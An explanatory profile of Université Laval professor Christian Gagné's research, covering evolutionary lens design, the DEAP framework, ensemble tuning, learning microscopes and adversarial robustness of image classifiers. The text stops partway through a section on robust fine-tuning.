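# Christian Gagné: Career, Research and Public Positions

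## Engineering training and evolutionary computation, 1998–2012

Christian Gagné is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Université Laval in Quebec City and the founding director of its Institute Intelligence and Data (IID). According to his home page, he also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post funded through the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, and is an associate academic member of Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute in Montreal.

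Gagné started as a research assistant in Université Laval's computer vision laboratory in 1998, while still an undergraduate, according to his CV dated 3 January 2026. He earned a degree in computer engineering there in 2000 and a doctorate in electrical engineering in 2005. Marc Parizeau supervised his doctorate and remained a regular co-author for another decade. The thesis applied evolutionary algorithms, which are search methods modelled on natural selection, to pattern recognition and the design of optical lenses.

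Marc Schoenauer, a French specialist in evolutionary computation, sat on Gagné's thesis committee. Gagné then spent 2005–2006 as a postdoctoral researcher at INRIA Saclay, a centre of the French national computer science institute, and part of 2006 at the University of Lausanne. He published with Schoenauer and others on genetic programming, a type of evolutionary algorithm in which the candidate solutions are computer programs. He then worked in industry for two years. As a consultant at Informatique WGZ in Quebec City, he wrote reports on pursuit-evasion problems, in which one party hunts another. As a research analyst at MacDonald, Dettwiler and Associates, a Canadian aerospace company, he worked on sensor networks for wide-area surveillance in 2007–2008. Laval appointed him assistant professor in 2008.

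### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm maintains a population of candidate solutions, varies them at random and keeps the better ones. It suits problems where a computer can score any proposed solution but nobody can calculate the best one directly.

To illustrate the steps, suppose a farmer has 62 metres of fencing and wants the rectangular pen with the largest area. A pen x metres wide is 31 − x metres long, so its area is x(31 − x). In whole metres, the largest area is 240 square metres, at a width of 15 or 16. Because this answer can be found with school algebra, it is easy to see how well the algorithm is doing.

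The programmer first picks an encoding. Five binary digits are enough to represent any whole width from 0 to 31. The starting population is random, for example 3, 10, 20 and 29 metres, encoded as 00011, 01010, 10100 and 11101. The algorithm ranks candidates by a score called the fitness function. Here the score is the area, which is 84, 210, 220 and 58 for the four widths.

The program next selects parents by tournament, drawing a few candidates at random and keeping the fittest. If one tournament draws 3 and 10 and another draws 20 and 29, the parents are 10 and 20. Crossover then cuts both parents at the same random place and swaps the tails. A cut after the second digit turns 01|010 and 10|100 into 01100 and 10010, which represent widths of 12 and 18 metres. Their areas, 228 and 234, are both larger than either parent's.

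Mutation then flips an occasional digit. Flipping the fourth digit of 10010 gives 10000, a width of 16 metres, and the area reaches 240 square metres. Flipping the first digit instead would have given a pen 2 metres wide with an area of 58 square metres, which would probably have lost its next tournament. The children replace the parents, and the next cycle, or generation, begins.

The same loop can solve other problems. It can design optics if a list of lens curvatures replaces the rectangle's width and a measure of sharpness replaces its area. Practitioners call the method a genetic algorithm when the candidates are strings of digits, as here, and an evolution strategy when they are lists of real numbers that mutation nudges up or down. The drawbacks of this generality are computing time and uncertainty. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, Thibault, Gagné and colleagues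 (2005) point out that a hard problem may need millions or even billions of evaluations, with no guarantee that the search will find the best answer.

Pattern recognition, the other subject of Gagné's thesis, is part of machine learning, in which a program adjusts a model to examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. To learn to recognise handwritten digits, a model receives thousands of labelled images. The programmer then tests it on new ones, because a model can fit its examples closely and still fail on images it hasn't seen. One such model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function to the next layer. A deep neural network has many layers. Training usually begins with random weights. The program measures the error on some examples,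 calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes the changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. The calculation uses the gradient of the error, which makes it practical to fit millions of weights but requires the error to vary more or less smoothly with them, whereas evolutionary computation needs only a score for each candidate solution.

### Lens design against human experts

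A lens system should focus light from each point of a scene onto a single point of the image. In practice the rays miss slightly, so the designer chooses curvatures, thicknesses and spacings to keep the errors small. By 2002 software could improve a rough design in small steps, but it tended to settle on the best design near the starting point, so the result depended heavily on the skill of the initial designer.

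In *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms*, Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau (2002) set out to automate the whole task of lens design. They tested their approach on the Monochromatic Quartet, a problem from the 1990 International Lens Design Conference. Contestants had to arrange four spherical lenses of ordinary glass, with a combined focal length of 100 mm, to give the sharpest image in light of a single wavelength. Distortion had to stay below 1% and each lens had to be at least 2 mm thick, but there was no upper limit on size. The eleven best human entries fell into two families of similar designs, which the organisers believed to be the best possible.

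The Laval team described a lens system by fifteen numbers: seven surface curvatures, four glass thicknesses, three gaps between lenses, and the position of the stop, the aperture that limits the light. In binary, these make a string of 242 digits. The program itself calculated the last curvature and the size of the stop so that every candidate had the required focal length and light-gathering power. It also corrected physically impossible candidates, such as those with overlapping lenses.

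To score a candidate, the program traced rays through it at three angles (0°, 10.5° and 15°) and measured how widely they scattered around the point where they should have met. It expressed this scatter, called the blur spot, as a root-mean-square (RMS) distance in millimetres, averaged over the three angles. Fitness was 1/(1 + RMS), which approaches 1 as the blur shrinks. If distortion exceeded 1%, the program divided the score by the percentage of distortion. A system with a blur of 0.0019 mm therefore scores 0.998, and the same blur with 2% distortion scores 0.499. Good designs differ only in the third or fourth decimal place, but this is enough for tournament selection, which depends only on which candidate scores higher.

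The team ran the genetic algorithm thirty times, with 5,000 candidates over 1,000 generations. The best design had a blur of 0.0019 mm, against 0.0024 mm for the best human entry, which Beaulieu and her co-authors reported as a 23% improvement. They measured both designs with a commercial optics program instead of their own ray tracer, to avoid favouring the evolved lens. The comparison is still not quite even, because the human designs were twelve years old and the evolved one was the best of thirty runs on a computing cluster.

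A second experiment used genetic programming to evolve short programs that edited an existing lens system, with instructions such as moving to the next surface, adding a little to its curvature or multiplying the gap behind it. Applied to the best design from the first experiment, the programs cut the blur to 0.0016 mm, 34% below the human figure. When they started from four flat plates of glass, their best result was 0.0039 mm, 60% above the human figure. As Beaulieu and colleagues observed, the improved designs kept the layout they started with, a sign that the search was probably only local. The paper won the best-paper award in the evolvable hardware category at the 2002 Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference (GECCO), the field's main meeting.

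Gagné continued the work in his thesis and then in a 2008 article in *Applied Soft Computing*, with Simon Thibault of the Montreal optics company ImmerVision as a fourth author. *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007), a contest entry based on the same work, describes the main change. A human designer sketches a lens, lets software refine it, looks at the result and sketches again. The new method kept the software but replaced the designer with an evolution strategy. The team tried two strategies. In SA-ES, each number in a design has its own step size, which evolves along with it. CMA-ES also adapts to how good values of different numbers are related.

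On the Quartet, SA-ES reached a blur of 0.00167 mm, again 23% smaller than that of the best human entry, 0.00218 mm. The human figure differs from the 2002 one; such small values shift with the choice of rays and the position of the image plane. CMA-ES reached 0.00393 mm, which would have ranked in the middle of the 1990 field, with a design that looked like a rediscovery of a human one. According to the slides Gagné and colleagues prepared for the contest, the winning SA-ES lens was 23 meters long.

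Gagné is a co-author of *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) because of that lens. The paper collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms that surprised their makers. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic organised it, choosing the anecdotes from 90 submissions and making everyone behind a chosen one a co-author. Gagné and his three collaborators on the lens are among more than fifty co-authors; the paper's general argument, about creativity in evolving systems, came from the organisers. They placed the lens under misspecified fitness functions, cases in which the score rewards something other than what the experimenter wanted. According to the paper, the evolved system met every formal specification and beat the earlier designs "by a factor of two", but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick.

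The slides include the measurements, so their smaller margin of 23% is more reliable. Human designers had also taken advantage of the missing size limit, though less freely. The best human entry of 1990, whose dimensions appear in the 2002 paper, contains a lens about 22 centimetres thick, more than twice the focal length of the whole system. One published solution was no more buildable, and *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992) says that it may not be practical and that the problem did not require it to be. In the 2002 experiment, the Laval team had capped every thickness at 250 mm, which would have ruled out a 20-metre lens.

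A more realistic test came from INO, the National Optics Institute, whose experts had designed a small near-infrared imaging lens for a client on a budget of about 40 hours. This specification did limit the system's size, to 44 mm, and it required 75% of the light from a point to fall within a circle 15 micrometres across. According to the slides, the experts' lens needed a circle of 33.3 micrometres at worst and the SA-ES lens one of 11.68. The 33.3 figure is hard to reconcile with the 2005 paper, which describes the experts' design as just meeting the specification. That paper compares the lenses on a different measure, the RMS spot, and reports that the evolved lens was better by a factor of almost two, which may be the source of the "factor of two" in the anecdote.

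Thibault and his co-authors then simulated building twenty copies of each lens, with small random errors in the thickness, tilt and centring of the glass. The spot grew by an average of 300% for the human design and 850% for the evolved one. Nine in ten copies of the human design would have a spot below 32 micrometres, compared with 63 for the evolved design. An error in the thickness of a single element could enlarge the evolved lens's spot by 1,500%. Twenty copies make a small sample, but the gap is wide, and it wiped out the advantage the evolved lens had without manufacturing errors. This did not surprise Thibault and his colleagues, because an experienced designer discards fragile shapes by feel, while the fitness function did not penalise them. They proposed adding manufacturing tolerance as a further objective. The team already had a version of the algorithm that weighed image quality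 against estimated cost and returned a range of compromises.

The 2007 contest was the Humies, an annual award for machine-made results that rival human ones. Gold that year went to another optics project, on polymer fibres, and Gagné's CV lists no prize from the contest. Evolution strategies are still used in lens design. *Constrained optimization of a zoom lens with CMA-ES algorithm* (2025), from the French laboratories of Thales and Inria, replaces the usual gradient-based methods with one of the two strategies the Laval team used.

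### Open BEAGLE and DEAP

Both 2002 experiments ran on Open BEAGLE, a C++ framework that Gagné and Parizeau presented at the same conference. Such frameworks provide the parts of an evolutionary algorithm that stay the same across problems, and users write the rest.

Open BEAGLE was flexible enough to run both methods used in the lens experiments. The genetic algorithm evolved fixed-length strings in one population of 5,000, while genetic programming evolved tree-shaped programs of varying size in five populations of 1,000, arranged in a ring, with each passing ten migrants to the next. The team had to add only the parts specific to optics: a library for tracing rays, the fitness formula, and the instructions the evolved programs could use. Gagné and Parizeau set out the principles behind this flexibility in a 2006 article on genericity in evolutionary software. They had also worked on a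 distributed version, in which one computer manages the population and sends candidates to others for scoring. This suits evolutionary algorithms well, since scoring usually takes most of the time and each candidate can be scored independently.

As an assistant professor, Gagné applied the methods to new problems. He returned to the sensor networks of his industry years, studying where to place a limited number of sensors to cover as much ground as possible. Defence Research and Development Canada gave him a $138,121 contract for this work in 2009–2011, and in a 2010 paper he, Vahab Akbarzadeh, Albert Ko and Parizeau used CMA-ES to place sensors while accounting for terrain. Another project evolved low-discrepancy sequences, sets of points that fill a space more evenly than random ones and so make some numerical calculations more accurate. It won the best-paper award for real-world applications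 at GECCO 2009, held in Montreal with Gagné as local chair. A third line of work addressed a problem specific to genetic programming, the tendency of evolved programs to grow longer without getting better.

This group produced DEAP (Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms in Python). "DEAP: Evolutionary Algorithms Made Easy" appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in July 2012. Its authors, in alphabetical order, are François-Michel De Rainville, Félix-Antoine Fortin, Gagné, Marc-André Gardner and Parizeau. De Rainville and Gardner were Gagné's students.

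In DEAP, the user explicitly assembles an algorithm from components. The creator builds new data types at run time. For the farmer's pen, the user would declare that a candidate is an ordinary Python list with a fitness attached, and that higher fitness is better. The toolbox stores functions under short names. The user registers the area formula as "evaluate", a one-point cut as "mate", a digit flip as "mutate" and a tournament as "select". The main loop calls these functions by name and fits in a few lines. The user can write it or use a ready-made one.

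A user moving from pens to lenses would change the candidate and the evaluation and could keep the same loop. To invent a different kind of algorithm, the user rewrites the loop, which is accessible as plain Python code. The user can also spread scoring across many processors by registering a parallel version of the function that applies "evaluate" to the whole population. In January 2026, Gagné's CV still listed DEAP and Open BEAGLE as open-source software, each with a public code repository.

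## From evolutionary algorithms to deep learning, 2013–2018

When DEAP appeared in 2012, Gagné's research still centred on evolutionary computation. By the end of 2018 he was publishing mostly on machine learning, and often on deep neural networks. He gives no reason for the change in his CV or on his home page, so any account of it has to be inferred from dated grants and papers.

Discovery grants, from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, fund a professor's own research programme over several years. Gagné's CV lists his first, $110,000 for 2009–2014, under the title "Enabling Autonomic Computing with Computational Intelligence". Autonomic computing means computer systems that manage themselves, and computational intelligence includes evolutionary algorithms. His second, $195,000 for 2014–2019, was for "Adaptive Learning Methods for Deeply Embedded Devices", which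 are small computers built into other machines. The next grant, in 2019, was the first with deep learning in its title.

Judging by his publications, Gagné seems to have moved first from evolutionary algorithms to machine learning in general, and then to deep learning. He had ten papers at GECCO or in its companion volumes between 2009 and 2013, and his CV lists none there since. Over the next three years he wrote about data mining, forecasting and decision-making under uncertainty. The first title to mention convolutional networks, the usual deep networks for images, dates from November 2016. Laval promoted him to associate professor in 2013 and to full professor in 2018.

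Gagné already had experience in machine learning when he moved toward deep learning. Half of his thesis had been about pattern recognition, and he had taught an introductory machine learning course since 2009. He also remained involved in evolutionary computation, joining the editorial board of *Genetic Programming and Evolvable Machines* in 2013 and sitting on the executive committee of the field's professional group from 2017 to 2023.

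### Tuning a group of models together

In 2012 Gagné, his doctoral students Julien-Charles Lévesque and Audrey Durand, and Robert Sabourin of the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal used an evolutionary algorithm to build ensembles, groups of models that vote on each answer. In 2016 three of them built ensembles with a different search method.

*Bayesian Hyperparameter Optimization for Ensemble Learning* (Lévesque, Gagné and Sabourin, 2016) deals with hyperparameters, the settings a programmer fixes before training, such as how far to move the weights at each step. As in lens design, the program has to search by scoring candidates, but each score requires training a whole model, so the search was limited to 100 or 200 trials instead of millions.

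Bayesian optimisation uses so few trials efficiently. After each one, the program fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. The model predicts the error for any untried setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best result to date. That setting may have a low predicted error or lie in a region the program has hardly explored.

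Other researchers had already built ensembles from the models left over at the end of such a search. But that search looks for models that are good on their own, and these may all make the same mistakes. Lévesque and colleagues changed the score to the error of the whole ensemble once the new model has joined it. Their ensemble has a fixed number of places, twelve in one set of experiments. Each round goes as follows:

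1. The program empties one place, taking the places in turn.
2. It tries every model trained so far in the gap and records the ensemble's error each time. This is cheap because it has stored the models' predictions.
3. It fits the Gaussian process to these errors, chooses new hyperparameters and trains one new model.
4. It fills the place with whichever model, old or new, helps the ensemble most.

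For each example, the team used a score that equals the square of the share of models that are wrong. This is smoother than counting the ensemble's wrong answers. If all twelve models misclassify an example, correcting one leaves the majority wrong and the count unchanged, but it lowers the squared score from 1 to 0.84. Correcting the last wrong model lowers the score by only 0.007, so the search favours models that help where the ensemble is weakest.

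The team compared the method with ordinary Bayesian optimisation on 18 public datasets, first with support vector machines, an older type of classifier, and then with a mixture of learning algorithms. In both cases the new ensembles were significantly more accurate than the best single model and than an ensemble of leftovers. The gain varied widely. With support vector machines, the new ensembles had an error of 0.81% on a dataset of car evaluations, compared with 1.56% for the leftovers, but on census data both had an error of about 15.4%. The team also tuned convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, where the advantage was small but statistically significant over ten repetitions. The comparison didn't include an evolutionary algorithm, so it doesn't show that Bayesian optimisation worked better than one.

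### A microscope that learns as it works

Microscopists also need to limit their trials, because every test image uses up some of the sample. Durand, who finished her doctorate in 2017, and Flavie Lavoie-Cardinal of the CERVO Brain Research Center in Quebec City led the microscopy project, with Gagné as a co-author.

Their instrument was a STED microscope, which shows details too fine for an ordinary light microscope. One laser makes dye molecules glow, and a second suppresses the glow around the edge of the illuminated spot, leaving a much smaller spot to scan across the sample. The light also destroys the dye, an effect called photobleaching, so a setting that gives a sharp first image may ruin the second. In *A machine learning approach for online automated optimization of super-resolution optical microscopy*, Durand, Wiesner and colleagues (2018) mainly adjusted the power of each laser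 and the time spent on each pixel. They balanced image quality against photobleaching and, in some experiments, imaging time.

Biologists usually look for good microscope settings before taking their real images, but the new system did both at once. For each imaging goal, it kept a statistical model of how the settings affect the result. Before each image, it used a technique called Thompson sampling to draw a random version of each model consistent with the data so far. The draws vary most where there is little data, so untested settings sometimes look best and get tried. An expert saw the predicted trade-offs as a cloud of points and chose one. The microscope took the image, the expert rated its quality, and the system updated its models.

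Two neural networks then replaced the expert. One, trained on images an expert had rated, scored the quality of each new image. The other, trained on the expert's earlier choices, picked the trade-off.

The team compared the new method with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm, which found several good trade-offs but only after taking many poor images. With the new method, 100 images were enough to search 768 combinations of settings for three dyes. One dye, Alexa633, bleaches so easily that the team knew of no published STED work with it. It gave some high-quality images once the system settled on an excitation power fifteen times lower than for another dye. In living neurons, where the team could take only 80 images per trial, quality improved during the session and photobleaching stayed below 50% after two images.

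The hardest test combined STED imaging with a pulse of light meant to trigger a response at a single point on a neuron. The share of attempts that achieved both a local response and a good image rose from 10.7% at the start of a session, when exploration was mostly random, to 29.4% at the end.

Another experiment tested whether the microscope had to relearn its settings for each sample. On weakly stained neurons, the team limited the search to settings that had worked on strongly stained ones, and 19 of 50 images met the targets for quality and photobleaching. With settings learned on the weakly stained sample, 39 of 50 did. This is good evidence for learning during imaging, at least when samples vary as much as these. The quality-scoring network also needed retraining for some new structures, though fewer than 100 images could be enough.

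Gagné continued the collaboration. Bouchard, Wiesner and colleagues (2023), in *Resolution enhancement with a task-assisted GAN*, introduced a neural network that generates a synthetic high-resolution image from a low-resolution one, which is gentler on the sample to acquire. The microscope takes a real STED image only when the network's prediction is too uncertain. According to a 2024 review, *The rise of data-driven microscopy powered by machine learning*, this could cut exposure to light by up to 70%. Another review, *Self‐Driving Microscopes*, identifies 2023 as the first year in which most super-resolution microscopy work used deep learning.

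### Specialists against adversarial examples

Gagné's third line of work in these years concerned the vulnerability of deep networks to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. An attacker can adapt the calculation used in training to find which changes to an image's pixels would increase the error. These changes can be too small for a person to notice, yet the network is often very confident in its wrong answer. An image made to mislead one network often misleads others.

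The usual defence, adversarial training, adds altered images to the training set, but it protects mainly against the kinds of attack that the set includes. Mahdieh Abbasi, another of Gagné's doctoral students, proposed with him in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (2017) that a system should instead refuse to classify suspicious images.

Abbasi and Gagné began with 5,000 altered training images and recorded the wrong class each one was assigned to. Images from a given class were mostly mistaken for a few others, so they made two lists for each class. The first contained the most common wrong classes, added in order until they covered at least 80% of the errors, and the second contained all the remaining classes, including the original one. They trained a specialist network on each list, which made twenty specialists for ten classes, and added a generalist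 trained on all the classes.

Each class is on exactly one list in each pair, so ten specialists and the generalist can vote for it. If all eleven do, the system averages their outputs, and its confidence is high. If no class gets all eleven votes, the system averages the outputs of all twenty-one networks.

Suppose that altered pictures of cats are usually misclassified as dogs. The generalist may well answer "dog", but one specialist covers cats and not dogs, so it cannot answer "dog" and may still answer "cat". "Dog" wins outright only if the alteration fools all eleven networks that cover dogs, each trained on a different selection of classes. If even one gives another answer, at most ten of the twenty-one networks answer "dog". Each network puts nearly all its confidence in its own answer, so the average confidence for "dog" can hardly exceed 10/21, or about 0.48. A system that rejects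 everything below 0.5 will reject the picture.

Abbasi and Gagné tested this on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. They used a separate network to make altered images by three methods, and compared the specialists with a single network and with an ensemble of five generalists. The specialists gave most of the misclassified images a confidence below 0.5, although they had not trained on any altered images. Ordinary MNIST digits were hardly affected, but on CIFAR-10 the system also gave low confidence to some ordinary photographs that it had classified correctly, and would have rejected them. None of the attacks in these tests was designed to get around the defence.

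### Attackers who know the defence

Four months later, Warren He, James Wei and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the missing test. Their paper, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), studied three defences, including the ensemble of specialists, that each combine several weaker ones. They assumed an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. Their attack succeeded on every image in a sample of up to 100 MNIST digits. Every network that could vote for the wrong answer did so, so the ensemble gave that answer the highest possible confidence.

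With the defence, the alterations had to be 81% larger than for a single network, but they were still small. The tests by He and colleagues did not include CIFAR-10, because the networks described for it were so inaccurate that even ordinary images got low confidence. Their result still refutes the main assumption of the 2017 design, that an attacker can't mislead all the relevant networks at once. The other two combinations also failed, and the group concluded that researchers should always test defences against adaptive attackers.

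Abbasi and Gagné returned to the idea with Arezoo Rajabi and Rakesh Bobba of Oregon State University in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020). They proved that if each network is very confident in its answer, disagreement among the networks limits the ensemble's confidence to about 0.5. This result justified a fixed threshold, whereas other methods need a new one for each dataset. They also sorted their tests by how much the attacker knows. The paper won the best-paper award at the 2020 Canadian AI conference.

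When the attacker knew nothing of the ensemble, one common attack on MNIST got past a single network 48% of the time, five generalists 24% and the specialists 19%. A stronger attack got past the specialists 54% of the time. When the attacker had full access, a simple ten-step attack on MNIST succeeded 67% of the time against a single network and 14% against the specialists. On CIFAR-10 the rate fell from 94% to 34%, only modestly better than the 46% for five generalists, and the specialists also made more errors on ordinary photographs.

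This only partly answered He and colleagues. For the attack method closest to theirs, Abbasi and her co-authors assumed that the attacker knew the design of the defence but not its exact weights, and so had to develop the attack on a copy. The system rejected 74 of 100 altered digits, and some of the 26 it accepted were so distorted that a person might also misread them. The Berkeley group had attacked the ensemble itself, a test that the 2020 paper did not repeat.

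In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) cite the Berkeley result and acknowledge that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Thomas Philippon, then a master's student, tried a different kind of ensemble based on error-correcting codes, a method from communications engineering. Each class has a code of, say, sixteen binary digits, and each of sixteen networks learns to predict one digit. The system picks the class whose code is closest to the predicted one. If every pair of codes differs in at least eight places, three networks can be wrong without changing the answer, so an attacker has to cause errors in at least four.

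Other researchers had proposed this defence in 2019 and reported 57.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but an adaptive attack reduced that to below 5% a year later. In their version, groups of four networks shared most of their layers. Philippon and Gagné made the networks fully independent and tested them with several attacks that were adapted to the defence and had full access to the networks. The attacks could change each pixel by about 3% of its range. Under the strongest attack, accuracy was 1.4% when four networks shared layers, 7.1% when two did and 26.4% when none did. Ordinary ensembles scored almost zero. Longer codes, which tolerate more errors, did no better, probably because they made the networks' tasks more alike. Adversarial training, with separate altered images for each network, raised accuracy under attack to 41.6% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 85.8% to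 80.7%.

These experiments provide the test that was missing in 2017 and 2020, and they support the original intuition that diversity among networks helps. They also show that diversity alone achieves little, since an attacker still defeats the best of these systems on more than half of the images, even with small pictures and only ten classes.

Researchers outside the group still give the idea some credit. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) names Abbasi and Gagné as the first to seek robustness in image classification by combining models, and cites further evidence that diverse ensembles withstand attacks better than single networks. However, the results it cites for the specialists come from standard attacks not designed for them. Under the adaptive attacks that He and colleagues called for, the 2017 ensemble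 offers no dependable protection and the 2023 one offers partial protection. Gagné seems to have moved on. None of the 2024 and 2025 robustness papers in his CV mentions ensembles in its title, and one of them, on a property called margin consistency, is about detecting fragile decisions from inside a single network.

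## The Canada CIFAR AI Chair and research on reliable networks, 2019–2026

Gagné became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2019, a year after his promotion to full professor. The chairs date from 2017, when the federal government launched a national AI strategy and wanted to attract researchers to Canada and keep those already there. A chair is a research grant with a title, and its holder remains a university employee. CIFAR, the charity that runs the programme, receives support from the governments of Canada and Quebec and from private donors. Gagné's CV lists C$500,000 for 2019–2025 and another C$500,000 for 2025–2030, which raises the annual amount from about C$83,000 to C$100,000.

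The national strategy works through three institutes, in Edmonton, Toronto and Montreal, and most chairholders belong to one of them. Gagné belongs to Mila, the Montreal institute, about 250 km from his office. Mila lists him as an associate academic member, and Laval still employs him. Two of his doctoral students, Jonas Ngnawé and Sabyasachi Sahoo, list both Laval and Mila as affiliations on their papers.

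### Learning from a few labelled images

Gagné's 2019–2025 Discovery grant of $246,000 funded "Deep Learning with Little Labelled Data". *Associative Alignment for Few-shot Image Classification* (Afrasiyabi, Lalonde and Gagné, 2019) addresses an extreme case, in which a network must learn five new classes from only one or five pictures of each. Arman Afrasiyabi was then a doctoral student under Gagné and his Laval colleague Jean-François Lalonde.

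Researchers usually began by training a network on many pictures of other classes, the base classes. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features, and a last layer turns the features into class scores. Retraining the whole network on only five pictures per new class makes it memorise those pictures, so researchers froze everything except the last layer. The features then stay the same, even if they suit the new classes badly. Afrasiyabi and colleagues retrained the whole network and used pictures from the base classes to prevent memorisation.

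To choose which pictures to borrow, they first retrained only the network's last layer on the new classes, then ran the base pictures through the network. If one new class was huskies and the network labeled most wolf pictures "husky", wolves counted as related to huskies. They kept the ten most closely related base classes for each new class. During retraining, the network learned to classify both the new and the borrowed pictures, while the program pulled the features of each new picture toward the average of the borrowed pictures for its class and away from the averages for the other classes.

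On *mini*-ImageNet, a collection of 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, one network reached 80.4% accuracy with five pictures per class, compared with 76.6% without the alignment and 78.6% for the best earlier method. With one picture per class it reached 59.9%, below the 62.6% of an earlier method. Alignment helped more when the network moved from everyday objects to bird species, raising accuracy with five pictures per class from 64.9% to 70.4%. About 12% of the borrowed pictures fitted their new class poorly, but removing them made little difference.

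Large pretrained models have since reduced the need to borrow examples, because few everyday classes are new to them. The network in the *mini*-ImageNet tests was first trained on 64 base classes with 600 pictures each. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned pictures and can sort photographs into classes given only their names. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a new task, as the standard workflow, with particular benefits when labelled data are scarce. Gagné co-authored the paper, which uses the same bird photographs as the 2019 one but mainly examines whether the fine-tuned model withstands attack.

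### Finding fragile decisions

Gagné had used ensembles of specialists to try to make a whole system harder to mislead. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) accept that even the best networks remain vulnerable on some images, and try to identify those images as they arrive. The work was partly funded by DEEL, a $5.9 million project on dependable and explainable learning in aerospace. Gagné was one of the applicants, and the partners included Thales, Bell, CAE and Bombardier. Speed matters in aerospace because software that interprets an aircraft's camera feed has no time to simulate an attack on every frame.

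A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and answers with the highest-scoring class. For an image x, Ngnawé and colleagues define two margins:

- The input margin, d_in(x), is the size of the smallest change δ that makes the answer for x + δ differ from the answer for x.
- The logit margin, d_out(x), is the highest logit minus the second-highest.

In most of the paper, the size of a change is the largest difference in any single pixel value. A decision is fragile at a threshold ε if d_in(x) ≤ ε. The main threshold is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

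Engineers would like to know the input margin, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network. An attack can estimate it by searching for the nearest image that changes the answer, which takes many passes through the network. Calculating the logit margin takes one subtraction after a pass that the network makes anyway. The logit margin can stand in for the input margin if the model is margin-consistent, meaning that ranking images by either margin gives the same order. For any two images, d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) if and only if d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂).

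Here are three pictures with invented figures:

| Picture | Cat logit | Dog logit | Fox logit | Logit margin | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 19/255 |
| B | 6.3 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 10/255 |
| C | 5.2 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3/255 |

The model answers "cat" each time. Only C is fragile at 8/255, and a cut-off of 1.5 on the logit margin separates it from the others. A new picture with logits of 4.9, 4.1 and 2.0 has a logit margin of 0.8, so the system flags it without running an attack. The flag means that a small change could turn "cat" into "dog", though the answer may still be right.

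Suppose another picture, D, has logits of 7.0, 3.5 and 2.0 and an input margin of 5/255. D is fragile and B is not, but D has the larger logit margin, 3.5, so any cut-off high enough to flag D also flags B. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a perfect cut-off exists for every threshold ε if and only if the model is margin-consistent.

No real network meets that condition exactly, so the team measured how close 32 of them came. Nineteen classified CIFAR-10 and thirteen CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. All had gone through some form of adversarial training, because an ordinary network is fragile on practically every image, which leaves almost no robust images to separate from the fragile ones. The team estimated input margins for 10,000 test images and compared the two orders with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Thirty of the networks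 scored between 0.68 and 0.85. A score of 0.8 means that about nine in ten pairs of images are in the same order by both margins.

With the cut-off set to catch 95% of the fragile images, these thirty networks also flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust ones. That is good enough for choosing which images to check with a slower method, but a person reviewing every flagged image would check many unnecessarily. Results were similar for five networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection, where τ ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 and false alarms from 25% to 36%.

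The method failed on two CIFAR-10 networks, with τ at 0.28 and 0.43. Catching 95% of their fragile images meant also flagging about 83% of the robust ones. One of the two was the third most robust of the nineteen, so a high robustness score doesn't guarantee an informative logit margin. Both were trained with methods that deliberately enlarge input margins, which may partly explain the failure. The team partly fixed the problem by adding a small network that estimates the input margin from the features. They trained it on 5,000 images whose margins they had estimated with an attack, and it cut the false alarm rate to 51% and 33%.

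Users of the method must therefore first attack a sample of images to check the model and choose a cut-off. For margin-consistent networks, attacking 500 images was enough to estimate accuracy under attack on all 10,000 fairly closely.

The paper leaves adaptive attacks on the detector to future work. The detector would have flagged the altered images that the team examined, because their logit margins were tiny. But they were tiny because the attack used searches for the nearest point at which the answer changes, where the top two logits are almost equal. In the invented example, an attacker allowed 8/255 needs only 3/255 to turn picture C into a "dog" and can use the rest to make "dog" win clearly. The Berkeley group's objection to the 2017 ensemble therefore applies here too if someone uses the logit margin to detect attacks, but it matters less for the stated purpose of finding ordinary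 images on which the model is vulnerable.

### Making pretrained models robust

Robust fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a new task using adversarial training. Earlier researchers had argued that it works only if the pretraining was robust too, but robust pretraining takes a lot of computing power, and most freely available models have had no adversarial training. Ngnawé and colleagues looked for a way to start from those models.

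They found that the standard procedure, which alters the training images at full strength from the start, often prevents the model from learning the task at all. In one test, Swin, a widely used image model, had to distinguish 100 aircraft variants. After 50 epochs (passes through the training images) with alterations of up to 4/255, it classified only 7.7% of unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy had stayed near zero for more than 30 epochs. Across their tests, the longer this delay lasted, the lower the final accuracy was.

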